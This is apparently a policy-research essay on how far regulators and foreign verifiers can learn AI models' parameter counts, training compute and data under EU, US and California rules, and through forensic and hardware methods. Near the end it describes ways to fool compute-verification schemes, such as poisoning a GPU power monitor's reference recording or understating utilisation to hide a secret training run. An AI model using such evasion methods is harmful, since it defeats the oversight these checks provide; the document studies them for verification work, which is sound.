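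In July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice, a voluntary set of commitments that developers can follow to comply with Article 53. Meta declined to sign it and xAI signed only the chapter on safety, so both had to comply in some other way. For companies that signed in full, the Commission's *Model Documentation Form* gives three audiences different levels of detail. The AI Office can see the total parameter count, the amount of data and the training compute to two significant figures, along with the training time in calendar days and chip-days. National regulators can see a size band, the amount of data to one significant figure and the order of magnitude of the compute. Customers can see only the size band.

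The highest of the eight size bands covers everything above 1 trillion parameters. Estimates of GPT-5.5's size based on its recall of obscure facts ranged from 1.5 trillion to 9.7 trillion, and a customer couldn't tell from the band which was closest. The bands would be more useful for a smaller model such as GPT-4o. Erdil's estimate (200 billion) and Li's first one (720 billion) fall in different bands, so a customer could use a completed form to rule out at least one. Annex XII refers to the "number of parameters" and doesn't mention a range, so the Code seems to give customers less detail than the law does.

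### What the AI Office could check

The AI Office could use a completed form to estimate training compute by both of the usual methods, but the rule of thumb requires the number of active parameters, and the form gives only the total. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, of which 49 billion are active, so using the total would overestimate its pretraining compute by a factor of 33.

Officials can still estimate training compute, because developers also have to enter how much compute the model uses for a sample task, such as generating 100,000 tokens. At 2 FLOP per active parameter per token, V4-Pro would need about 9.8 × 10^15 FLOP for that task. An official could use that figure to calculate that the model has 49 billion active parameters, then multiply by 6 and by 33 trillion training tokens to get 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute.

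National regulators can see the sample-task figure to the same precision as the AI Office. They can combine it with the rounded amount of training data, which for V4-Pro would be 3 × 10^13 tokens, to estimate training compute at 8.8 × 10^24 FLOP. This is a much better estimate than the order of magnitude they are supposed to receive.

The form's sample entries illustrate the hardware route. They list 400,000 chip-days on A100s, 200,000 chip-days on H100s and 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP. At peak speed, those chips could perform about 2.8 × 10^25 FLOP in that time, so reaching the listed total would require 86% utilisation, roughly twice the usual level. The entries presumably don't describe a single model, but an official would have good reason to question a developer who submitted them.

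The form records the size of the training data, which can differ from the number of tokens the model processed. OpenAI's dataset for GPT-3 contained about 500 billion tokens, but training used only 300 billion. An official would have to look in the developer's written description of the training process for the number of passes through the data.

### Requests, notifications and the open-source exemption

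Under the European Commission's *Transparency Chapter*, part of the Code, developers keep the documentation up to date and give the AI Office items from it, including these figures, only when the Office asks. They must keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release. Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, and can cover only items that are "strictly necessary" for the work of the Office or a national regulator. Article 78 of the Act requires officials to keep what they receive confidential. The Code encourages developers to consider publishing the documentation, but doesn't commit them to it.

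Developers must notify the Commission, without being asked, when a model reaches 10^25 FLOP, the level at which the Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk". RiskTemplate's *EU AI Act GPAI model obligations* (2026), a compliance guide, gives the deadline as two weeks after the model reaches the threshold or the developer can reasonably foresee that it will. Because developers plan their compute in advance, the notice could arrive before training ends. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk. A model's presence on that list would suggest, but not prove, that it had reached 10^25 FLOP, because the Commission can add models for other reasons.

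A developer doesn't have to prepare either set of documents for a model it releases under a free and open-source licence, as long as it publishes the parameters and information on the model's architecture and use. This exemption doesn't apply to models that pose systemic risk.

The limit may well affect DeepSeek, because V4-Pro's training compute is close to the threshold. DeepSeek has no duty to document the total if it is 9.9 × 10^24 and the licence qualifies, but the AI Office can demand the full set of figures if it is 1.1 × 10^25. The exemption depends on a number that an exempt developer doesn't have to record, although the Office could ask for information to check whether the exemption applies.

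### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties have applied to new models since August 2, 2025, and developers have until August 2, 2027 to comply for models already on the market. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the duties by demanding documents, evaluating models, ordering corrective measures and imposing fines. An amending law, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, as 高 (2026) reports in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* for the Chinese business news site Yicai. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models still took effect on schedule.

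The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler's firm represents developers in dealings with the Office. He describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative, and thinks the requests show that it now expects companies to have drafted their documentation.

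It is unclear whether the Office has asked any developer for a parameter count or a compute total. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told the news site Euractiv (*L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*) that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they prevent theft of their models, what access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor use after release. More than 30 companies received questions about copyright. A company that ignores a request can expect a second one and then a fine. Fines for breaking the rules can reach 3% of annual turnover.

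The Office could probably obtain the figures much more easily than check them. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the leading companies, which might let officials inspect training records directly.

Martino Lena (2026) argues in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices* that such access is necessary but not sufficient, because companies still partly define what they are complying with. Her examples concern safety testing, but compute has the same problem, because each developer uses its own method of counting FLOP until the Commission adopts a standard one. However, developers must describe their method on the form, so officials can see whether a total includes compute used for synthetic data or discarded runs.

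### The public summaries of training data

Every developer of a general-purpose model must also publish a summary of its training data, and the open-source exemption doesn't cover this duty. The European Commission issued a template for the summary in July 2025. Developers have to list the large public datasets they used, name their web crawlers and give the dates of collection, according to the Commission's *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright* (2026). They also have to list the top 10% of the web domains they took material from. Smaller companies can list the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

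The developer reports the amount of text by ticking one of three boxes: less than 1 billion tokens, 1 billion to 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The middle band covers a ten-thousandfold range. GPT-3 (300 billion tokens) would fall in the middle band, and DeepSeek-V3 (14.8 trillion) and V4.1-Flash (45 trillion) would both fall in the top one.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra EU AI Act public summary of training content* places the current flagship's text training data in the largest size range and gives its EU release date as September 3, 2026. The *GPT-5.5 EU AI Act public summary of training content* gives the same size range, so readers can't tell whether Astra was trained on more or less text than its predecessor. The GPT-5.5 summary also covers every later release of that model, so OpenAI can update the model without publishing new figures.

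The top band implies a rough lower limit on training compute. Passing 10 trillion tokens through a model once takes 6 × 10^13 FLOP for each active parameter. If Astra has 100 billion active parameters, training took at least 6 × 10^24 FLOP, and if it has 500 billion, at least 3 × 10^25. The first figure is below the European threshold and the second is above it, but the summary doesn't give the parameter count, so a reader can't tell which figure applies.

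Maynard, who collects these summaries on a personal website, compared 11 of them, six in the top size band and five in the middle one. Grok 4.5, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3 Pro shared the top band with an open model of 3 billion parameters. Training a model that small on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP, less than GPT-3 took in 2020. Maynard found that developers differed more in their answers about sources than in their size bands.

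At first, the large developers mostly ignored the template. OpenAI released GPT-5 five days after the duty began. Both OpenAI and Google published only brief descriptions of their data, much as they had for earlier models. Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* found that these did not "remotely resemble the level of detail" the template requires. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) searched for every summary published by January 12, 2026 and found five, none from a major developer.

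By December 2026, the total had risen to 80, according to the AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a website that continues the same work. Enforcement probably explains much of the increase, since the Commission had pursued companies without a summary. The lab has graded 64 of the 80 summaries for transparency and usefulness. Small European developers such as Pleias did best. GPT-6 Astra's summary got a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, and DeepSeek-V4's got a D+ for both. According to the lab's notes, GPT-5.5's summary follows the template's structure but often gives general information where the template encourages detail. The graders can't see the training data, so even a high grade isn't evidence that a summary is true.

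The lab also lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but don't seem to have one, though it calls this analysis preliminary. The summary is the only document that European law requires developers to publish. Fourteen of the models are Google's and six are Anthropic's, including Claude Opus 4.6. The list also includes OpenAI's gpt-oss, although OpenAI published the model's size and chip-hours, and recent models from IBM and Writer, the two companies with the highest scores in the 2025 transparency index.

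### The federal duty that ended in 2025

The United States introduced a confidential reporting duty before Europe did. In October 2023, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to tell the federal government if they were training, or planned to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23. The companies had to report how they protected the model, who held its weights and how it performed in safety tests. The order didn't specifically require a parameter count, a token count or a compute total.

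It did require anyone with a computing cluster capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report the cluster's location and total computing power. That threshold is equivalent to about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. At 40% utilisation, a cluster of that size would take 29 days to perform 10^26 FLOP. These reports could have been more useful to a verifier than a developer's own total, because they would sometimes have come from a cloud company rather than the developer.

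President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, after its reporting duty had lasted less than 15 months. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute for GPT-4, Gemini 1.0 Ultra and GPT-4.5 are all below the order's main threshold.

### California and New York

California's AB 2013, in force since January 1, 2026, requires developers to publish a summary of their training data in twelve categories, including the general size of the datasets. It does not require a parameter count or compute total. xAI tried to block the law in court, citing the Fifth Amendment's protection of property and the First Amendment's protection of free speech. A federal court ruled against xAI in March 2026, as Orr (2026) reports in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*. xAI is appealing, and has meanwhile published a European summary for Grok 4.5.

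California's training data disclosure law has revealed little so far. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) describes the first filings from OpenAI and Anthropic as general, with no details of particular datasets.

SB 53, California's law on frontier models, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, including fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). It doesn't require developers to publish the compute figure. Most of the duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a transparency report for each new frontier model, covering their assessments of catastrophic risk and any outside evaluators. A system card that includes this information satisfies the requirement, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts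 AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025). Developers that leave model size, compute and token counts out of their system cards can therefore continue to do so.

The threshold may exclude many leading models. If Sam McCandlish's statement about the 2026 Claude models is right, most of them aren't frontier models under SB 53, and Anthropic could leave them out of its transparency reports. Anthropic publishes system cards for its models anyway. But if another company published no report for a new model, an outsider couldn't tell whether the model was below the threshold or the company was breaking the law.

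Every three months, large developers also send the state a confidential summary of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) points out that neither SB 53 nor the European Code specifies what information developers must disclose about such models. It suggests that developers report, among other things, the share of computation for running models internally that goes to these models. It would let developers give the most sensitive details only to regulators or trusted third parties.

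There are also doubts about whether California can check what companies tell it. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, says the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and relies on the press, whistleblowers and the suspicions of the state's attorney general. An earlier version would have required independent audits from 2030, but lawmakers dropped the requirement to address opponents' concerns, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly.

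Ziosi and colleagues (2026) are more hopeful in *Trust but Verify*, a review for the Carnegie Endowment. They describe SB 53 as trusting companies to manage risks and disclose their evidence, while giving public bodies the power to verify their claims. They concede that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. Their view is compatible with the advocacy group's complaint, because a state can have the power to check a claim but lack the staff or data to do it. The review discloses that one of its writers has since joined Anthropic and another has joined the California agency that receives the confidential summaries.

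New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and due to take effect in January 2027, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours. It doesn't require them to publish a model's parameter count or training compute.

### Who can see each figure

In the table, "none" means that the law doesn't require the figure. A developer can still volunteer it.

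| Duty | Audience | Parameters | Training compute | Training data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act documentation, using the Code's form | AI Office, on request | Total, to two significant figures | Total, to two significant figures, plus chip-days | Amount, to two significant figures |
| Same | National regulators, through the AI Office | Size band | Order of magnitude | Amount, to one significant figure |
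| Same | Customers | Size band | None | Type and origin |
| AI Act notification | European Commission | None | Whether it reaches 10^25 FLOP | None |
| AI Act summary | Public | None | None | One of three size bands, with sources |
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Federal government | None | Whether it passes 10^26 FLOP, plus cluster capacity | None |
| AB 2013 | Public | None | None | General size, with a high-level summary |
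| SB 53 | Public and state government | None | None | None |
| RAISE Act | Public and state government | None | None | None |

For recent models on the European market, the figures have largely become confidential rather than disappeared. A company that has released a closed general-purpose model there since August 2025 must have all three figures on file, and a regulator can demand them. The regulator could also learn details that OpenAI left out of the GPT-3 paper, such as the number of chip-days.

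The claim is much weaker for older models. OpenAI withheld GPT-4's figures in March 2023, and for more than two years no law clearly required it to give them to anyone. The European deadline for older models is August 2027, and regulators may never receive the figures for a model withdrawn before then.

Models that a company keeps for its own use may also be exempt from the Act's reporting requirements, because its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before release. This exemption could cover the systems that most speed up a company's own research, at least until the company sells them.

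### Could a foreign or international verifier get them?

A foreign government has no right to see the confidential European figures, but Article 78 allows the Commission to share confidential information with regulators in other countries where necessary, if an agreement between them guarantees adequate confidentiality. A British or Japanese regulator could therefore in principle receive a compute total. The provision doesn't mention international bodies, so an inspectorate created by a treaty would probably need its own legal basis.

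Even a regulator willing to help an inspector from another country would depend on what the AI Office already had. Under the Code, the Office can request only what it or a national regulator needs for its work under the AI Act, so it couldn't ask OpenAI for a figure just to pass it to that inspector. An American company might also object to the EU sharing the company's trade secrets with a rival power, and the US government might support the objection.

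The United States has even less to share. SB 53's confidential summaries go to California and don't have to include compute, and the federal reporting requirement that might have produced useful records has ended. Europe and the United States also use different definitions. A model trained with 5 × 10^25 FLOP, for example, must be reported to the European Commission but isn't a frontier model under California law. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with European and other rules, and finds that disagreements over key definitions and scope may look minor but have held up legislation.

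A treaty could close much of this gap by requiring developers to also send the Code's form to an international inspectorate. This would add little paperwork, since companies that signed the Code in full have already agreed to record this information for the models they sell in Europe. Without a treaty, a foreign verifier's best option is to ask the developer, because the confidentiality rules bind the officials who receive the figures but don't stop the company from sharing them.

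## What a verifier can establish from the evidence that remains

A foreign verifier can ask a developer for its figures, but the developer may refuse or give false ones. The verifier's findings then depend mostly on how much of the model it can obtain.

### Four levels of access

A verifier has the least to guess when a model has open weights and a full report, because the parameters can be counted directly from the files. *DeepInfer-Mac* (2026), a paper on running DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on a laptop, counts 748.495 billion parameters in the model's files. Without the Engram memory, the total is 551.881 billion, which matches DeepSeek's rounded figure of 552 billion. An earlier count of 754.6 billion was less than 1% too high because it included 6.1 billion scaling factors that belong to the storage format.

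If the developer publishes a token count, the verifier can then estimate pretraining compute to within about 10%, and published chip-hours allow a second estimate. But outsiders can check the token count only if the developer also releases the dataset.

Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B is a case of open weights without the other figures. Alibaba has published neither a token count nor a technical report for it, as Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026) note in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*

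When a closed model has a public interface, outsiders can observe only its answers, speed and price, from which they can estimate its size to within a factor of about 3 at best. Epoch AI's compute estimates for such models can be off by a factor of 3 to 30, and many models have no estimate. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders can't observe even its answers.

| What outsiders can reach | Parameters | Training compute | Training data |
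|---|---|---|---|
| Open weights and a full report | Measured | Estimated closely, if the report is honest | Measured if the dataset is public, otherwise only stated |
| Open weights, no data or compute figures | Measured | Estimated within the range of plausible token counts | Amount not known; weak tests for particular texts |
| Closed model with an interface | Estimated, often poorly | Estimated poorly or not known | Mostly not known, apart from a size band in a European summary |
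| Model used only inside the company | Not known | Not known, apart from a ceiling set by the company's chips | Not known |

### Training duration

For a model with open weights, the token count is usually the number missing from the rule of thumb for estimating training compute. Training leaves marks on the weights, but these depend on the developer's methods as well as on how long training lasted.

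*Model Zoos* (2022) tested whether a network's weights can be used to predict how many passes it made through its training data. The researchers trained about 50,000 small image-recognition networks, the largest with 11.3 million parameters, and saved each one after every pass. They then predicted the number of passes from simple statistics about the weights in each layer. The predictions explained 91–99.9% of the variation when the networks differed only in their random starting values, but only 11–36% when the learning rate, training algorithm and other settings also differed. A verifier rarely knows a commercial developer's settings, so the lower range is the more realistic guide.

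Some features of the weights hardly change with training. In *A Two-Parameter Weibull Framework for Diagnosing Transformer Weight Distributions*, Ding (2026) measured how the sizes of individual weights are distributed in 12 language models. The 11 with published token counts were trained on between 300 billion and about 36 trillion tokens. In the feed-forward layers, which hold much of a model's parameters, the median value of Ding's shape statistic was always between 1.186 and 1.204. Untrained random weights give about 1.20. The statistic therefore hardly varied across a roughly 120-fold difference in training data.

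Ding wasn't trying to estimate token counts, and another statistic might estimate them better. The typical size of the weights, for example, varies more than tenfold between models and layers, but it also depends on how the developer initialised and trained the model.

Zhang and colleagues got closer to measuring exposure to data. A language model stores a row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary, and training moves a row away from its starting values when that token appears in the data. Many models also have spare rows that match no token, which show what an untrained row looks like. For ordinary tokens whose frequency in public text they could measure, Zhang and colleagues plotted that frequency against the length of the token's row (the square root of the sum of its squared numbers). They then used the curve to estimate how often certain single-byte tokens, the fragments a model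 uses to spell out characters that have no token of their own, had appeared in the training data of four open-weight models.

For MiniMax-M3.1-Flash, the result was within about 12% of an estimate based on public text. For Qwen3.8-27B, it was off by a factor of 4, and for two other models by factors of 50 to 60. The method fails for those two because rows grow longer as tokens become more common, but only up to a point that differs between models, after which they get shorter.

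The method was much better at detecting tokens a model had never seen. Thirteen byte values can't occur in valid text, and in all four models exactly the 13 rows for those values showed no sign of training.

Even a perfect version of this method would give only relative frequencies, such as two occurrences per thousand tokens. To convert these into totals for Qwen3.8, Zhang and colleagues had to use the figure of 36 trillion tokens that Alibaba reported for the earlier Qwen3.

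### A model with a withheld token count

Suppose a model's files show 50 billion active parameters, but its developer withholds the token count. Each training token takes 6 × 50 billion, or 3 × 10^11 FLOP. DeepSeek has published counts from 14.8 trillion tokens for V3 to 45 trillion for V4.1-Flash, so 15 to 60 trillion is a reasonable range for a recent model of this kind. Pretraining compute is then

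3 × 10^11 × 1.5 × 10^13 = 4.5 × 10^24 FLOP

at the low end and 1.8 × 10^25 at the high end. The model crosses the European threshold of 10^25 at about 33 trillion tokens, well inside the range, so the verifier can't say whether the developer had to notify the Commission.

Reinforcement learning widens the range. If post-training used almost no compute, the low end stays at 4.5 × 10^24. If post-training made up 30% of the total, the high end rises to 2.6 × 10^25, and pretraining on only 23 trillion tokens would put the model over the threshold. The weights don't show how the developer divided its compute between pretraining and post-training.

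A hardware record could show whether the total exceeded the threshold. If the developer's cloud provider confirmed that the whole project took 10 million H100-hours, the total would be between 1.1 × 10^25 and 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP at the usual utilisation of 30–50%. That whole range is above the threshold.

The missing token count matters less for a smaller model. If all of Qwen3.8-27B's parameters are active, pretraining it on 36 trillion tokens would take 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, and pretraining alone would reach 10^25 FLOP only at about 62 trillion tokens.

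### Where a model came from

Weights are much better evidence of a model's ancestry than of how long its training lasted. *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025) compares two models' weights and calculates the probability that they would be so similar if they had been trained separately. The researchers ran the test on 21 models with the Llama 2 architecture, including 12 that other developers had fine-tuned from Llama 2. It gave an extremely small probability of coincidence for all 69 related pairs. It also confirmed that Miqu-70B, a leaked Mistral model, derives from Llama 2 70B.

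The test can expose a developer that reports only the compute for its own fine-tuning and presents the result as a model trained from scratch. If the test links the model to Llama 2, for example, the verifier knows that the total should include Llama 2's pretraining and can look up Meta's figures for it.

*Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) describes a similar test that uses a model's outputs or the probabilities it assigns to text. Models tend to memorise recent training text better than earlier text, so the order of the training data leaves a faint pattern in their behaviour. The researchers tested fine-tuned versions of Pythia, a family of open models with public training data. For all but four of them, the probability of finding the pattern by chance was at most 10^-8. But the test requires a record of the order of the original model's training data,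 and few developers publish one.

### Particular texts and mixtures of data

A membership inference attack is a test of whether a given text was in a model's training data, usually based on how well the model predicts the text. Researchers often evaluate these attacks by AUC, the chance that a text from the training data gets a higher score than one from outside it. Random guessing has an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect attack has an AUC of 1.

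The way researchers chose the texts inflated some early results. One popular benchmark used Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training texts and articles from after 2023 as non-training texts. Without using the language model, a simple word-counting program could identify 94.7% of the training texts while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest, only because the articles' wording had changed over the years.

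Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe this problem in *CheckMIABench* and avoid it by using copies of the Pythia models that the developers saved late in the first pass through the training data. They compared texts each copy had already been trained on with texts scheduled for later in training. Pythia's developers had shuffled the data, so the two groups shouldn't differ in any other way. Six published attacks had AUCs between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, none significantly better than chance. They caution that attacks may still work on some kinds of text, such as code.

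Stronger attacks exist, but they are expensive. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) trained many reference models to compare with the target model. Their attacks beat chance on models with up to a billion parameters, but the AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. A verifier would struggle to train reference models close to the size of a frontier model.

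*What Hard Tokens Reveal* (2026) reports better results with an attack that takes less compute and looks at the tokens the model was least confident about. On one dataset, its AUC was 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.77 for the 70B version. For the 8B model, it identified 12.4% of the training texts at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of other texts. If a verifier used it at that threshold on 1,000 documents, 100 of which were in the training data, it would correctly flag about 12 and wrongly flag about 9, so it couldn't prove much about any single document.

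A publisher with 10,000 articles would be in a better position, because the same attack would flag about 1,240 of them if the developer had used them all and about 100 if it had used none. But the publisher would have to set the threshold using similar articles that were certainly not in the training data, a requirement the Wikipedia benchmark did not meet. Wang and colleagues' solution requires saved copies and the order of the data, and the developers of Llama and Qwen publish neither.

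Other methods try to recover the overall mixture of data. In *WARP*, Huang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) imitate the steps of training with a series of blends between a model's weights before and after fine-tuning. At each step they measure which kinds of sample text would push the model in the direction it actually went. Their best estimates of each category's share were off by an average of 4.6 percentage points for BERT and 10.4 for GPT-2, compared with 15.4 for guessing equal shares.

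*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) searches public text for documents that would have a similar effect on a model to the hidden training data. On a news classification task, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for random documents and 88% for the real training data. The selected documents may be good substitutes even if the developer never used them.

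Both methods need the model's weights from before the training being studied. Open-weight developers often release a base model as well as a fine-tuned one, so a verifier may be able to study the fine-tuning. Pretraining starts from random weights, which developers seldom publish. Huang and colleagues also used fine-tuning sets of only 5,000 examples, with three to ten known categories, which is a much easier problem than reconstructing a mixture of 30 trillion tokens.

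### Does a verifier need public figures?

People who work on verifying AI agreements could reasonably argue that the decline in disclosure matters little, because a serious agreement would give inspectors access that no outsider has now. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) sets out an early version of such a scheme. Software built into each AI chip would occasionally save a fingerprint of the part of the model in the chip's memory. The developer would have to keep a transcript of every training run, including its data, its settings and intermediate versions of the model. When an inspector found a fingerprint, the developer would have to produce a transcript of a training run that led to it. Faking a transcript should be very hard.

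Inspectors wouldn't have to check every chip. Suppose a run of H FLOP takes T days, and each chip performs a FLOP a day. The run then occupies H/(aT) chips. If the world has C chips, the fraction involved is

q = H / (aTC),

and the chance of missing the run after checking s random chips is about (1 − q)^s. Shavit assumed 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. A run of 10^25 FLOP in 30 days would occupy about one chip in 7,800. Allowing for chips that happened to save no fingerprint that month, inspectors would have to check about 19,000 chips a month for a 90% chance of finding one that took part. Shavit put the staff needed at 232 inspectors, slightly fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021.

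The assumed stock of chips is equivalent to 30 million H100s. OpenAI's computing capacity in 2025 was equivalent to about 1.4 million H100s, and Epoch AI put OpenAI's share of the world's AI compute at 10–15%, which implies a world total of 9–14 million. So Shavit's estimate wasn't too low for the stock at the end of 2025, though that stock is growing fast.

Later proposals also rely on declarations. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have a technical body rerun some workloads to check whether they match the declarations. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording a fingerprint of all data that enters or leaves a data centre, so that the operator can later be asked to show that its declared work accounts for the traffic. *Tools for Verifying Neural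 Models' Training Data* (2023) describes how an auditor with a training transcript could test whether the developer used the data it claims to have used.

In all these schemes, the developer gives its figures to the inspectors but doesn't have to publish them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* proposes six largely independent ways of checking compliance, and lists public information only as a less robust supplement.

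Researchers have begun testing parts of such schemes. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a sensor to the power supply of one Nvidia H200 and recorded the current while the chip was idle or running a small language model for users. A program built from these recordings, with no examples of training, flagged at least 99.9% of the five-second periods that contained hidden training, even when Kimpson used five methods to disguise it. In a continuous test, it caught all 188 episodes of hidden training, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce more than 1,100 false alarms an hour.

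An operator could also cheat by training while the inspectors were recording the declared work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold so that 5% of the periods in a reference recording would exceed it. Adding 18 periods of training to the 340 in that recording brought training to just over 5% of the total, which raised the threshold into the range of scores that training produces. The monitor then missed one form of hidden training completely and gave no sign of a fault. Testing the monitor with a known training job didn't reveal the problem, because it still detected that job.

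*Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that its technical methods could probably be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress. The methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programmes, are closer to ready.

Public figures are useful partly because inspectors need to know what is normal. Suppose an operator declares a run of 10^25 FLOP and says its chips achieved 20% utilisation. If they actually achieved 40%, the run needed only half the declared chip time, and the operator could have used the other half for a secret run of the same size. Published utilisation figures range from about 14% for one stage of training Beam to 44%, by one way of counting, for DeepSeek-V3, so 20% isn't obviously false. Figures for similar models on similar chips would show whether 20% was plausible. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists estimating the best achievable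 utilisation for a given job as an open research problem.

Outsiders also use published figures to calibrate their estimates of closed models' sizes. This is a weaker argument against relying on a future agreement, because an inspectorate that received every developer's figures would have better data for calibration than outsiders have ever had.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) of METR argues that companies mostly learn about each other's work through public documents, that scientists outside the companies have different incentives and can't contribute without the evidence, and that nobody can judge an evaluator who publishes only a verdict. She is writing about the risk of losing control of AI, but her last point also applies to an inspectorate. If one reported, without publishing any figures, that a developer had stayed below 10^25 FLOP, outsiders would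 have to trust the inspectorate's honesty and its arithmetic.

Cotra's *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) responds to a proposal that the United States and China let each other see all their AI research. She thinks a large group of informed outsiders, including researchers at rival companies, could spot violations that a narrow set of rules would miss. She accepts that full transparency would destroy extremely valuable trade secrets, and she expects a more limited system based on auditors.

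Outsiders can check some published figures against each other. For example, anyone can find the inconsistent number in GPT-3's data table or compare Meta's chip-hours with DeepSeek's. But only an inspector with access to the chips or their records could expose figures that a developer had invented to agree with each other.

An inspectorate with the access that Shavit describes would find public figures useful but not essential. No such inspectorate exists yet, and chips can't save fingerprints of training runs that finished before the fingerprinting software was installed. For existing models, a verifier has to rely on old records and whatever the developers disclosed.

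### Models used only inside the company

Companies keep some of the most capable models internal for months before releasing them, and never release others. Charnock and colleagues note that Anthropic described its Mythos model as "widely used internally during the later stages of its development". When Anthropic published its loss curve in December 2026, 机器之心 reported that the curve revealed three generations of very powerful internal models.

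The forensic methods above need a model's weights, its answers or at least its price, so none of them works on a model that outsiders can't use. A company's chips set a high ceiling on its training compute. OpenAI had enough capacity in 2025 to perform 10^25 FLOP in about five hours, so its total capacity is almost no evidence of whether it trained a particular model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) warns that developers may learn to combine several small data centres for one large training run, so excluding these centres from monitoring may not be safe.

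Charnock and colleagues propose that developers report on their internal models every 90 days, and sooner if their use changes significantly. The reports would cover how an internal model is related to released ones, its scores on a few public tests, how long it works without human direction and what safeguards are in place. The list doesn't include parameter counts, training tokens or training compute. The relationship to released models could still help a verifier. For example, if a company reported that it had made an internal model by further training an open-weight one, the verifier would know the internal model's approximate size and a minimum for its training compute.

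Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders would find it hard to check such reports. They think developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written report could be used against them if the truth came out later. That deterrent is weak for a model the developer never releases, since the truth may not come out.

Direct access is the obvious remedy, and it has a precedent. METR has assessed the risk from internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and all four let it use their strongest ones, according to Charnock and colleagues. But Cotra describes several restrictions on that work. METR had to justify each question by its connection to the risk of misaligned AI, so it couldn't ask a company to "describe your training process in detail". Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and the companies could redact what METR published. For months, only a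 few people at METR could see and discuss all the evidence.

A verifier without even this much access would depend on people inside the company. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff and national intelligence work, none of which requires new technology. Whether they would uncover a hidden training run depends on how many employees knew about it and how loyal they were.
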